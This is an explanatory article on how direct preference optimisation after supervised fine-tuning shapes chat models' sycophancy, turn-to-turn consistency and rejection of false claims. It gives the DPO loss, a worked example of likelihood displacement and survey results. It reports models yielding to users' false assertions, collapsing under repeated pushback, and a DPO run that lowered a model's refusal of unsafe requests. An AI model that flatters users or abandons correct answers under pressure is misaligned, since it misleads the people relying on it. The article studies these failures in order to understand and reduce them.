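# Direct preference optimisation after supervised fine-tuning: effects on chat models' consistency and rejection of false claims

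## How preference training follows supervised training, and the two behaviours it may change

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Developers of chat models usually apply DPO after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which first fits a separate reward model to people's choices and then trains the chat model to earn a high reward.

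Preference training has obvious effects on a model's tone and helpfulness, but its effect on accuracy in conversation is harder to determine. The two behaviours that matter most for accuracy here are conversational consistency and false-claim rejection. Conversational consistency means keeping the same answer from turn to turn unless there is a good reason to change it. False-claim rejection means declining to accept or repeat a false statement, whether it comes from the user, a document or the wording of a question. A model that lacks these behaviours tends towards sycophancy, which means putting agreement with the user ahead of accuracy.

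Researchers disagree about how much the preference stage contributes to sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy in three open models at every stage of training and concluded that most of it was already there by the end of SFT. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that it more than doubled at the DPO stage of OLMo 3, one of those three models.

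### The training sequence

OLMo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because its developers published the data and a saved copy of the model (a checkpoint) for every stage of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole sequence. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text. It is then trained on another 100 billion tokens, weighted towards maths, code and question answering, followed by a shorter stretch of training on long documents.

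The resulting model can continue a text, but it does not reliably answer questions, and it has learned people's errors along with their knowledge. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half the population holds. A good model should contain information about the misconception, since it may need to correct it, but should not assert it in half of its replies on the subject.

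SFT trains a model to answer prompts. For the Instruct version of OLMo 3, which replies without a long chain of reasoning, the developers used about 2.15 million prompts with example answers, covering subjects from everyday chat to software tool use.

The DPO stage is much smaller, with about 260,000 prompts. For roughly half, the developers took the chosen answer from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected answer from a tiny one, Qwen3 0.6B. For most of the rest, GPT-4.1 graded answers from a pool of models, and the worst answer became the rejected one. The models that supply the answers in these pairs are called teacher models. During DPO, the loss measures how far the model being trained has moved from a frozen copy of the SFT model, called the reference model.

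Ettinger and colleagues compared further SFT with DPO on the reasoning version of the 7-billion-parameter model. More SFT on the chosen answers lowered its average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5, whereas DPO, which paired the same kind of answers with much worse ones, raised it to 72.9. They explain this by arguing that the gap in quality within a pair matters more than the quality of either answer.

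Reinforcement learning on checkable answers comes last. The model writes an answer, a program checks it, and training favours answers that pass. For maths, the program compares the result with a reference answer and returns 1 or 0; for code, it runs tests. Open-ended chat has no such checker, so another language model scores the answer from 0 to 1.

The scores of the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model show how differently the stages can act:

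| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (maths problems) | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (quality of chat answers) | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 67.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| PopQA (facts about little-known things) | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 |

In the PopQA row, recall of obscure facts improved at the DPO stage, then fell below its SFT level during reinforcement learning. Anyone comparing only the SFT and finished models would conclude that preference training had reduced recall.

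This order is now conventional. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the same three steps for the previous generation, following a recipe from an earlier open model, Tülu 3. Yang and colleagues call the progression from pretraining through SFT to preference training a quasi-standard. The last step varies more between developers.

### Why supervised fine-tuning comes first

The usual evidence for this order is an old experiment on a model called Zephyr. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) trained the pretrained model Mistral 7B in four ways. The SFT data were about 200,000 dialogues written by GPT-3.5. The preference data came from 64,000 prompts, each with four answers rated by GPT-4. The best-rated answer became the chosen one, and a random pick from the other three became the rejected one. Each training stage was a single pass over its data.

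| Training | MT-Bench (1 to 10) | AlpacaEval (% of comparisons won) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8 |
| SFT only | 6.64 | 85.7 |
| SFT, then more SFT on the best-rated answers | 6.19 | 78.5 |
| SFT, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1 |

MT-Bench consists of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 marks out of ten. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 chooses between the model's answer and one from an older OpenAI model. A model trained with DPO but not SFT did very badly on both. Tunstall and colleagues read its outputs and found that this was because it had not learned the chat format. For example, it correctly answered a riddle about overtaking someone in a race, but then kept printing the markers that separate speakers.

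It makes sense to run SFT before DPO. Both answers in a preference pair are normally well-formed replies that stop where they should, so comparing them teaches a model little about how to reply at all. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes SFT as the source of the instruction-following that preference learning builds on. DPO also needs a sensible reference model. Rafailov and colleagues use the SFT model when they have one. Otherwise, they first train a reference on the chosen answers, which amounts to a round of SFT.

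The experiment shows less clearly what DPO adds after SFT. The AlpacaEval score rose by 0.4 points, but each score has an uncertainty of about 1.2 points. The released Zephyr, with three passes of DPO, reached 7.34 on MT-Bench and 90.6 on AlpacaEval. Both benchmarks measure helpfulness, using a judge that Tunstall and colleagues describe as favouring wordy answers, even incorrect ones. The results show that a model must be able to hold a conversation before preference training helps it much, but they don't measure truthfulness.

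### A preference pair

An invented example illustrates a pair aimed at false claims. The question is one of the factual questions that *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) used to test how models respond to disagreement.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The user has asked what Magdeburg is the capital of, and the model has answered Saxony-Anhalt. The user now writes: "No, it's the capital of Saxony. I'm quite sure of that." |
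| Chosen answer | "Magdeburg is the capital of Saxony-Anhalt. Saxony is the neighbouring state, and its capital is Dresden." |
| Rejected answer | "You're right, and I apologise for the mistake. Magdeburg is the capital of Saxony." |

Both answers are fluent, courteous and about the same length. They differ in whether the model gives way, so training on the pair is meant to teach it not to. Nothing in DPO itself refers to truth, so the same procedure would train the model to give way if the two labels were swapped.

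Ordinary preference data contain very little of this kind. Only 10,000 of the prompts in OLMo 3's DPO stage are multi-turn conversations, and their follow-up messages are further requests, related questions or paraphrases. If general preference training changes how a model behaves under disagreement, it must do so mostly indirectly. Researchers who want a particular change have to write the pairs for it, but a dataset made up entirely of pairs like the one above contains no examples in which the user is right.

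### Three things that often run together

"More truthful" can mean that a model makes fewer false claims of its own, rejects false claims from users, or keeps a correct answer when a user objects. Improvement in one of these is weak evidence of improvement in another.

TruthfulQA is the best-known test for unprompted falsehoods. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that always answered "No comment" would get full marks for truthfulness. Lin and colleagues therefore also score how informative the answers are. Some questions contain a false premise, such as one about a reasonable defence against a suspected vampire, so the test isn't a pure measure of unprompted error.

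FActScore evaluates longer answers by splitting each one into separate factual statements and calculating the share that a reference source supports. An answer with 30 supported statements out of 40 scores 75%. A model can therefore raise its score by saying less and making only statements that are likely to be supported.

Neither test has a user who insists on anything. When the falsehood comes from outside, the model has to notice it before rejecting it, and that seems to depend on whether the claim is useful. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) added an unsupported premise to school arithmetic problems. Some premises supplied a number the model could calculate with, such as a price, while others were useless, such as a birthplace. All four models flagged the usable premises far less often than the useless ones, and went ahead with an answer far more often. The experimenters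 had not asked the models to check the premises, so the result describes default behaviour, and an unsupported premise need not be false. Still, it suggests that models are less likely to challenge a falsehood that fits the task than an odd one.

Holding an answer under pushback is a different behaviour, because the model has already committed itself. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) tested eight models with three turns of pressure under 13 conditions. On well-established facts they almost never gave in, and for every model the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the rate of giving in was 3.9% or lower. On logic puzzles, they gave in more often when the user's wrong answer took more work to check, adopting it in 6.4% of cases when a single clue refuted it and in 48.0% when refuting it took 12 or 16 clues.

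Studies of how models respond to pushback often take their questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. To test consistency, Blank and colleagues selected 1,000 MMLU questions that every model in their study answered correctly, then challenged each answer with 11 different objections, some mild and some blunt.

### Four ways an answer can go

When a model answers a question, is challenged, and answers again, there are four possible outcomes. Whether an outcome is a failure depends partly on what the challenge contained.

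| First answer → second answer | Challenge with no new evidence | Sound evidence for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right → right | Success | Success |
| Right → wrong | Failure: unsupported yielding | Failure: the evidence gave no reason to change |
| Wrong → right | Better answer, but no good reason for the change | Success: warranted updating |
| Wrong → wrong | The original error remains; keeping it is not a failure to resist pressure | Failure: stubbornness, or a switch to another wrong answer |

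A change from a wrong answer to a right one after pressure alone is hard to classify. SycEval, a widely used test that challenges models on maths and medical questions, labels it "progressive" sycophancy and includes it in the overall sycophancy rate. But SycEval gives the same label to a wrong answer that the model corrects after a valid objection, and *FIGS* (2026) criticises this for grouping warranted and unwarranted changes together. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) proposes a cleaner rule, which judges a change by the support available at the time, regardless of whether the new answer is true. A model may be given good evidence for a wrong answer, or a baseless assertion that happens to be correct.

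*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) gives models a passage that deliberately contradicts real-world facts, sets the passage's answer as the target, and counts a model as stubborn if it keeps its original answer. In a test of false-claim rejection, where the document is the source of the falsehood, the same reply would get full marks. Two papers can therefore score the same behaviour in opposite ways, and readers can only resolve the difference by checking what the model was told about its sources in each test.

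Ma and colleagues measure the two important changes separately:

- unsupported yielding rate = (answers that go from right to wrong after bare pressure) ÷ (answers that were right at first)
- warranted updating rate = (answers that go from wrong to right after evidence) ÷ (answers that were wrong at first)

They call the second one "rational updating". A plain flip rate, the share of all answers that change after a challenge, doesn't distinguish between the two. Suppose two models each get 60 of 100 questions right and each change 15 answers when challenged, a flip rate of 15%. If one changes 15 right answers to wrong ones and the other corrects 15 mistakes, the first ends with 45 right answers and the second with 75.

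The denominators can also mislead. Training that makes a model more accurate adds questions to the "right at first" group, and the model may well give up these new answers most easily. The yielding rate could then rise even if the model became no more likely to yield on any individual question. Blank and colleagues avoid this by using a fixed set of 1,000 questions. However, the set contains only questions that their weakest model can answer, and a test with no wrong first answers cannot show whether a model sticks to its mistakes.

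### Where a study starts

Finding out what the preference stage does requires comparing a model just before and just after it. Blank and colleagues make this comparison by running DPO, with different sets of preference pairs, on OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 checkpoints that have had SFT but no preference training. Any difference from the SFT checkpoint is then due to the DPO run and its data.

Other experiments start from a released chat model. Ma and colleagues apply DPO to four of these, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Released chat models have generally had some preference training already, so the "before" score includes its effects. Such a study can therefore show whether further DPO on purpose-made pairs changes a finished model, which is what most people who want to repair one need to know, but it cannot isolate the effect of the preference stage.

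Comparisons of released models have a related weakness, because training often continues after the preference stage. SmolLM3, which Yang and colleagues also scored, changed right answers to wrong ones on SycEval at a rate of 53.4% after SFT, 48.0% after its preference stage (which used a close relative of DPO) and 42.6% in its final form. Half of the improvement came after preference training ended.

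The example answers used in SFT often come from other chat models. The OLMo 3 developers, for example, replaced older answers in their SFT data with new ones from GPT-4.1. If the model that wrote the answers tends to flatter or back down, the model trained on them can pick up some of that habit before preference training begins.

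## What the DPO objective leads one to expect

DPO's loss, the quantity that training minimises, determines most of what DPO can and cannot teach a model. Rafailov and colleagues derived this loss by rearranging the mathematics behind reinforcement learning from human feedback.

### From preferences to a loss

Here x is the prompt, including any conversation so far, and y is an answer, with y⁺ for the chosen answer and y⁻ for the rejected one. The reward R(x, y) is a number for how good the answer is. The model in training gives the answer probability π(y | x), and the reference model gives it probability π₀(y | x). An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which is tiny for anything longer than a few words, so people work with natural logarithms. A log-probability of −20 means a probability of about two in a billion.

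The derivation assumes that people choose between answers according to the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ( R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The function σ turns any difference between the two rewards into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same amount to both rewards leaves the difference, and therefore the probability, unchanged.

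Next comes a goal for the model. It should write answers that earn a high reward without drifting far from the reference model, which means maximising the average, over the answers it writes, of

R(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

The second term penalises drift from the reference model, and the constant β sets how strong the penalty is. Without β, the term's average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

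This problem has an exact solution. The best possible model, π⋆, is

π⋆(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp( R(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The policy π⋆ multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward, then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over every possible answer, so that the probabilities add up to 1. This policy is optimal because the goal can be rewritten as a constant minus β times the divergence between π and π⋆, and that divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two distributions are identical. A larger β weakens the effect of the reward. If one answer earns 0.2 more than another, its odds against the other are multiplied by about 7.4 when β is 0.1, but only by about 1.5 when β is 0.5.

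Nobody can compute Z(x), because it involves every answer the model could conceivably write. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving for the reward:

R(x, y) = β log( π⋆(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) depends on the prompt but not on the answer. When the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other, it cancels. What remains contains only probabilities that a computer can read off the two models. Putting the model in training in place of π⋆, and asking it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, gives the DPO loss for one pair:

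loss = −log σ( β log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − β log( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ) )

DPO training lowers the average loss over all preference pairs. The quantity β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) is the model's implicit reward for answer y to prompt x, where π is the model being trained and π₀ is the supervised fine-tuned model it started from. Anyone with both models' weights can compute this reward and use it to rank answers.

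Each training step pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected one down. The push has a weight that starts at 0.5 for every pair and shrinks as the gap between the two answers' implicit rewards grows. With a small β, the two log-probabilities must move far apart before the push weakens, so the model drifts further from its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weight could make the model's text degenerate.

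### A worked example

Suppose a user insists on something false, and the SFT model leans towards agreeing. In the preference pair, the chosen reply corrects the user and the rejected reply agrees, and β is 0.1. The margin in this table is the change in the correcting reply's log-probability since the start of DPO training, minus the change in the agreeing reply's.

| Model | Log-probability of correcting | Log-probability of agreeing | Margin | Loss |
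|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −20 | −18 | 0 | 0.693 |
| After DPO | −22 | −30 | 10 | 0.313 |
| Another possible result | −15 | −23 | 10 | 0.313 |
| After a little DPO | −20 | −19 | 1 | 0.644 |

At the start of DPO, neither reply's log-probability has changed, so the loss is −log σ(0), or 0.693. After DPO, the log-probability of the correcting reply has fallen by 2 and that of the agreeing reply by 12, a margin of 10. Multiplying the margin by β = 0.1 gives 1, so the loss is now −log σ(1), or 0.313.

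Before training, the agreeing reply was about 7 times as likely as the correcting one. Afterwards, the correcting reply is about 3,000 times as likely as the agreeing one. Even so, the correcting reply's own probability has fallen to about a seventh of what it was. The loss would be the same if that probability had risen sharply, as in the third row, because the loss depends only on the margin.

The last row shows a different weakness, in which the loss has fallen but the model still prefers to agree. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that this can happen when the reference model favours the rejected answer strongly enough. DPO rewards improvement relative to the reference model, so a model that starts out very agreeable can improve and still be agreeable. By their own account, reinforcement learning with the same penalty would also settle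 on the rejected answer in such a case. Although they present the result as a break between DPO and reinforcement learning, its practical lesson is therefore more about the starting model than about DPO. A strong habit of agreeing learned in SFT may remain after preference training.

### Likelihood displacement

If DPO lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected reply, some other replies must become more likely. These may be reworded corrections, which would be harmless, or new ways of agreeing with the false claim.

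Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this effect likelihood displacement and worked out when it occurs. They define it as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen answers while training lowers the loss. By training on a single prompt with one-word answers, they showed that limited model capacity, the SFT phase and the complexity of having many examples are not necessary causes, although groups that had seen the effect earlier had blamed them. The prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. They call displacement catastrophic when the probability shifts to much worse answers, as it did here, and benign when it shifts to answers as good as the chosen one.

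Their explanation is geometric. A language model scores each possible next token by comparing its internal state with a vector stored for that token. A DPO step moves the state towards the chosen token's vector and away from the rejected token's. If the two vectors are similar, these moves largely cancel, and the remaining change can point towards a token with a very different meaning.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues used the model's internal states to score how similar the two answers in each preference pair were. They ran DPO separately on five groups of 512 pairs, ranging from the least to the most similar. The more similar the two answers were, the more probability the chosen answers lost, and in the least similar group the chosen answers gained probability. A simple count of the text the two answers shared did not predict this.

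This effect can defeat the purpose of the training. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own replies, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In over 70% of the pairs both replies were refusals, so training had mostly lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of another. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity prevented the fall. Adding to the loss an SFT term, which directly rewards a high probability for the chosen reply, also prevented it, but the refusal rate rose less than with filtering.

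By analogy, a pair like the worked example should be fairly safe, because its two replies differ in content. Pairs are riskier when both replies maintain the same position and differ only in politeness.

Later work suggests that displacement is common and persistent. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tracked individual chosen answers over four passes through the data. Of those that lost probability in the first pass, 99.63% kept losing it in each of the next three; a modified loss cut this to 4.21%. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found the same fall on test prompts the model had not trained on. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) attributes displacement partly to the logarithm, which magnifies changes to the rejected answer once its probability is low. In the worked example, the whole gain in margin comes from lowering the probability of the agreeing reply.

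It is harder to predict where the lost probability goes. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) cites a finding by Ren and Sutherland that DPO tends to concentrate it on the token that was already most likely at each position. If that token begins an apology, lowering the probability of one particular apology may not help much. Displacement should do the most harm where few answers are correct, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) connects it with reports that DPO damages mathematical reasoning. But OLMo 3's maths score rose by 14.5 points at its DPO stage, so displacement doesn't always have this effect. Razin and colleagues think displacement is often benign in general chat training.

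### What separates the two answers

The DPO loss has no term for truth, so DPO will use any feature that helps predict which answer is labelled "chosen". F-DPO, a later variant, adds a margin based on factual labels.

Length is the best-documented case. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on conversations in which the chosen answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7. After DPO, the model wrote answers about twice as long on average as those in the data, and a smaller β made them longer still. Longer answers have more room for false statements. Adding a length penalty to the loss brought the answers back close to their length after SFT.

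The choice of teacher models can introduce many such features at once. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, studied data in which one fixed model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected answer. If the first uses bullet points in a share a of its answers and the second in a share b, someone who sees only the bullet points can pick the chosen answer with accuracy

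½ + ½ × |a − b|

With shares of 80% and 40%, the figure is 70%. More data from the same two teachers will not reduce this figure, because their habits stay the same. Curci and colleagues tested whether this matters by training the SFT version of OLMo 2 1B on the same prompts with different answers. Data from many models, ranked by a judge, raised its average on four benchmarks by 4.80 points and its TruthfulQA score by 4.53. With data from single pairs of teachers, the average change was −0.14 points, and +0.34 on TruthfulQA.

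This is relevant to OLMo 3 because one fixed pair of teachers wrote about half of its preference data. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports that a language model searching those data for sycophancy flagged less than 1% of the answers, and that more of the flagged answers were rejected than chosen. Sycophancy still rose at the DPO stage, probably because the model learned a difference between the teachers that is hard to see in any single answer. This explanation fits the finding by Blank and colleagues that the ratio of the two teachers' sycophancy rates predicts the student's sycophancy.

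*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes two ways in which an irrelevant feature can influence DPO, even with unlimited pairs of the same kind. Chosen answers may have more of the feature, or it may correlate with one that matters. Confidence is an obvious candidate for such a feature in conversations about false claims. If the replies that correct the user are always firm and the ones that give way are always hesitant, the model may learn to be firm even when it is wrong. The paper's remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ only in the irrelevant feature, with the winner picked at random. Here, a tie would be two correct replies, one firm and one gentle.

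Researchers disagree about how good the chosen answers need to be. The developers of OLMo 3 argue that the quality gap between the chosen and rejected answers matters most. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the chosen answers limits the result, and that making the rejected answers worse helps little once they are clearly different from the chosen ones. The second view seems safer for factual accuracy, because a pair of false answers does not directly train the model towards the true one.

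The loss also treats each preference pair separately. A prompt may contain a long conversation, but DPO compares only two possible next replies to it. The loss does not compare the model's answer in the first turn with its answer in the third, or its replies to two wordings of one question, so training can improve consistency only through individual replies.

### What supervised training lacks

SFT on the same chosen answer would minimise −log π(y⁺ | x). This raises the probability of the correcting reply, so training on that reply alone cannot produce the displacement in the worked example. But the loss does not include the rejected answer, and SFT can raise the probability of both replies because they are about the same town and share most of their words. If the log-probability of the correcting reply rose from −20 to −17 and that of the agreeing reply from −18 to −14, the SFT loss would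 fall from 20 to 17, even though the model's preference for agreeing would grow from 2 to 3.

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) makes this argument and tests it on Ministral-8B. One copy of the model was trained with SFT and another with DPO, using the same legal data and training budget. The test measured how often each model gave the preferred answer in a new pair a higher probability than the other answer. On one test set, the original model scored 56.8%, the SFT model 60.3% and the DPO model 72.7%. On the other, the scores were 56.4%, 58.3% and 91.7%. DPO directly trains what this test measures, so the large gap doesn't show that the DPO model would write better answers.

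### How far the implicit reward generalises

A model that has learned to prefer true answers should also rank new pairs correctly. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared DPO's implicit reward with an explicit reward model, which scores each answer through an extra output layer. They trained both on the same preferences and counted how often each ranked the preferred answer first. The main experiment used three models (Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B), three training datasets and three random seeds, with β at 0.03 for DPO. They tested each reward on unseen pairs from its own training dataset and on five other datasets, which covered chat, summaries and long answers to questions.

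On unseen pairs from the training dataset the two were level, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of comparisons. On the other datasets it was ahead in over 90%. Across all their tests with changed data, the implicit reward was 3% less accurate on average and 7% less accurate at worst. Averaging their results for the nine combinations of model and training dataset gives a fuller picture:

| Reward | Same dataset | Other datasets |
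|---|---|---|
| Implicit (DPO) | 76.7% | 63.5% |
| Explicit | 76.6% | 66.3% |

Guessing would score 50%. Both the implicit reward from DPO and the explicit reward lost over ten points on unfamiliar data, so DPO's disadvantage is small compared with the loss they share. The implicit reward also sometimes did better. On RewardBench, a collection of harder tests, Gemma-2B's implicit reward scored higher than its explicit one after training on one of the three datasets, but lower after training on the other two.

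In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) traced the weakness to the implicit reward's reliance on specific words. They trained models to prefer four replies that expressed agreement with a statement over four that expressed disagreement. The explicit and implicit rewards both ranked the original replies perfectly. On paraphrases of these replies, the explicit reward model still scored 100%, but the implicit reward scored about 2%, far below chance. Training had raised the probability of particular words, which lowered the probability of other words with the same meaning.

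They then trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary preference data:

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Unseen pairs of the same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Unseen pairs of the same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths answers from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
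| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

These results change how the 2024 study should be interpreted. The implicit reward was weaker than the explicit one when the wording changed, but equal or better when the subject did. After maths training, neither carried over to chat and code. *RMGAP* (2026) reports a score of 55.4% on varied preferences for the implicit reward of a Tülu 3 model, against 62% to 70% for several explicit models. Those models had different training data, so the gap does not isolate the effect of DPO.

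A model can also rank answers well without being able to write them. Razin and colleagues trained a model to find a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. Its implicit reward distinguished right routes from wrong ones with 99.3% accuracy on new networks, yet the model could not write a single correct route. Conversely, a weaker implicit reward need not mean weaker writing on new material. In an early test, Rafailov and colleagues took models trained to summarise Reddit posts and had them summarise news articles. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summary to the human one in 36% of cases, against 26% for a model trained by reinforcement learning.

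### Predictions

- The effect of DPO on sycophancy should depend on the pairs, and different pairs should be able to push the same SFT model in opposite directions. If every dataset moved it the same way, the cause would have to lie elsewhere.
- With pairs that differ in accuracy, DPO should suppress false replies better than more SFT on the chosen answers. Experimenters have to check this in the replies the model writes, not only in how it ranks two given ones.
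- If the user is wrong in every pair, unsupported yielding should fall, but so should warranted updating, because refusing to give way is enough to predict the chosen reply. Adding pairs in which the user is right should reduce the damage.
- Gains should survive a change of subject more easily than a change in how the correct reply is worded. Training on many phrasings should help.
- When DPO makes factual answers worse, the chosen answers should have lost probability, especially in pairs with two similar replies. Removing those pairs or adding an SFT term should then help.
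- A model trained only on replies to a first objection may still give way to the third.

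## Surveys of released models, and what their measurements can show

Most surveys of sycophancy compare finished chat models with one another or with their base models, which have only been pretrained. These surveys cover many more models than a training experiment can. However, a chat model differs from its base model by every stage of post-training, so a survey can rarely show which stage caused a change.

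### When the user and the assistant disagree

In a real argument, a model may side with the user because the user's claim is plausible or because the user has supplied more information. Pan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs*, removed these influences by using artificial conversations about invented facts. The user might say that a chair is green and the assistant that it is yellow, and they might then disagree about a plate. Finally, the user asks what colour the chair is. The user's statement about the chair comes first in half of these conversations and second in the other half, so a preference for the latest statement cancels out. A second set of conversations uses letters and numbers instead of objects and colours.

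The score for a model is

bias = (answers matching the user − answers matching the assistant) ÷ (answers matching either)

A model that always follows the user scores +1, and one that always follows its own earlier statements scores −1. Pan and colleagues tested 26 commercial and 26 open-weight models in 2025. Most chat models favoured the user, with GPT-4o the most extreme at +0.70 for numbers and +0.86 for colours. Pan and colleagues describe base models and reasoning models as close to neutral. Scores calculated from their counts of answers show that this holds better for some families than for others:

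| Model | Numbers | Colours |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | −0.12 | +0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | +0.53 | +0.95 |
| Llama 8B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | +0.08 | +0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, base | +0.17 | +0.39 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, chat | +0.32 | +0.50 |
| Qwen 32B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | −0.03 | +0.51 |

The Llama models fit the description well. The Qwen base model already favours the user, and the reasoning version favours the user as much as the chat version does on colours. GPT-5's modest average is misleading because it scores −0.12 on numbers and +0.71 on colours.

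Pan and colleagues also read 100 reasoning traces from each of two reasoning models. In 88 traces from QwQ-32B and 65 from the Llama model in the table, the model looked for the most recent value, whoever had stated it. This rule produces a neutral score only because the test balances the order of the statements. When a user objects to an answer, the objection is always the most recent statement, so the same rule would favour the user. A neutral score is therefore weak evidence that a reasoning model will keep its answer when a user objects.

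### Using DPO to shift the bias

Pan and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to find out which kind of training produces user bias. DPO increased user bias in both models, whether the preference pairs came from HH-RLHF, which records people's choices between replies, or from UltraFeedback, which contains ratings by an AI model. SFT on worked solutions to maths and science problems reduced it in both.

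They conclude that preference training amplifies user bias, but the experiment changes both the training method and the data. It includes no SFT run on the chosen answers from the preference data and no DPO run on pairs of worked solutions, so ordinary chat data might increase user bias under either method. Both models had also already had preference training, so the result describes the effect of additional preference training.

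Pan and colleagues' second experiment is better evidence about DPO, because only the labels differ between its two versions. It used about 5,000 new conversations of the same artificial kind. In one version, the assistant's value was the chosen answer and the user's value was the rejected one; the other version swapped them. They trained seven chat models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on each version. The models shifted towards whichever value was labelled as chosen, as expected from the DPO loss. Training on colours also changed the answers about numbers, and vice versa.

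The shift also appeared in much more natural conversations. One test set had 1,848 debates in which the user and the assistant defended different philosophical positions. Another had 1,500 conversations built from longer debates on topics such as whether to expand the US Supreme Court. At the end of each conversation, the user asked for the model's own view. In both sets, models trained towards the assistant's statements sided with the user less often, and models trained towards the user's statements did so more often. Scores on maths, instruction following and general knowledge barely changed.

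This is impressive transfer from statements about coloured chairs. However, the scoring did not depend on which side was right. The experiment therefore shows that DPO can change whose side a model takes, which could make the model more or less accurate. Pan and colleagues warn that a strong bias towards the assistant could make a model harder to correct.

### Twenty-five turns of pressure

Each of these debates lasts only a few turns. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to a user who refuses to give up. Claude Sonnet 5 played a user who was convinced of a false claim and argued with the model under test for up to 25 turns. At each turn, Claude read the latest reply and chose one of 24 tactics, such as insisting that everybody knows the claim is true.

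A second copy of Claude Sonnet 5 judged every reply on a scale from 4 (firmly correct) to 0 (collapse). A collapse meant that the model asserted the false claim in its own voice as a general truth. A human annotator checked a sample of 100 turns and agreed with 88% of the judge's verdicts on whether the model had collapsed.

There were two scenarios, each with 100 opening questions. In the first, the question contained a false presupposition, for example that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors. In the second, the user asked for advice and took a stereotype for granted. This table gives the percentage of conversations in which each version of OLMo 3 7B had collapsed by a given turn:

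| Scenario | Version | Not correct at turn 1 | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 15 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False presupposition | Base | 52 | 68 | 75 | 75 | 76 | 77 |
| False presupposition | Instruct | 37 | 57 | 70 | 80 | 87 | 90 |
| False presupposition | Think | 37 | 57 | 70 | 77 | 85 | 88 |
| Stereotype | Base | 1 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Stereotype | Instruct | 0 | 17 | 27 | 33 | 41 | 44 |
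| Stereotype | Think | 0 | 25 | 45 | 50 | 59 | 62 |

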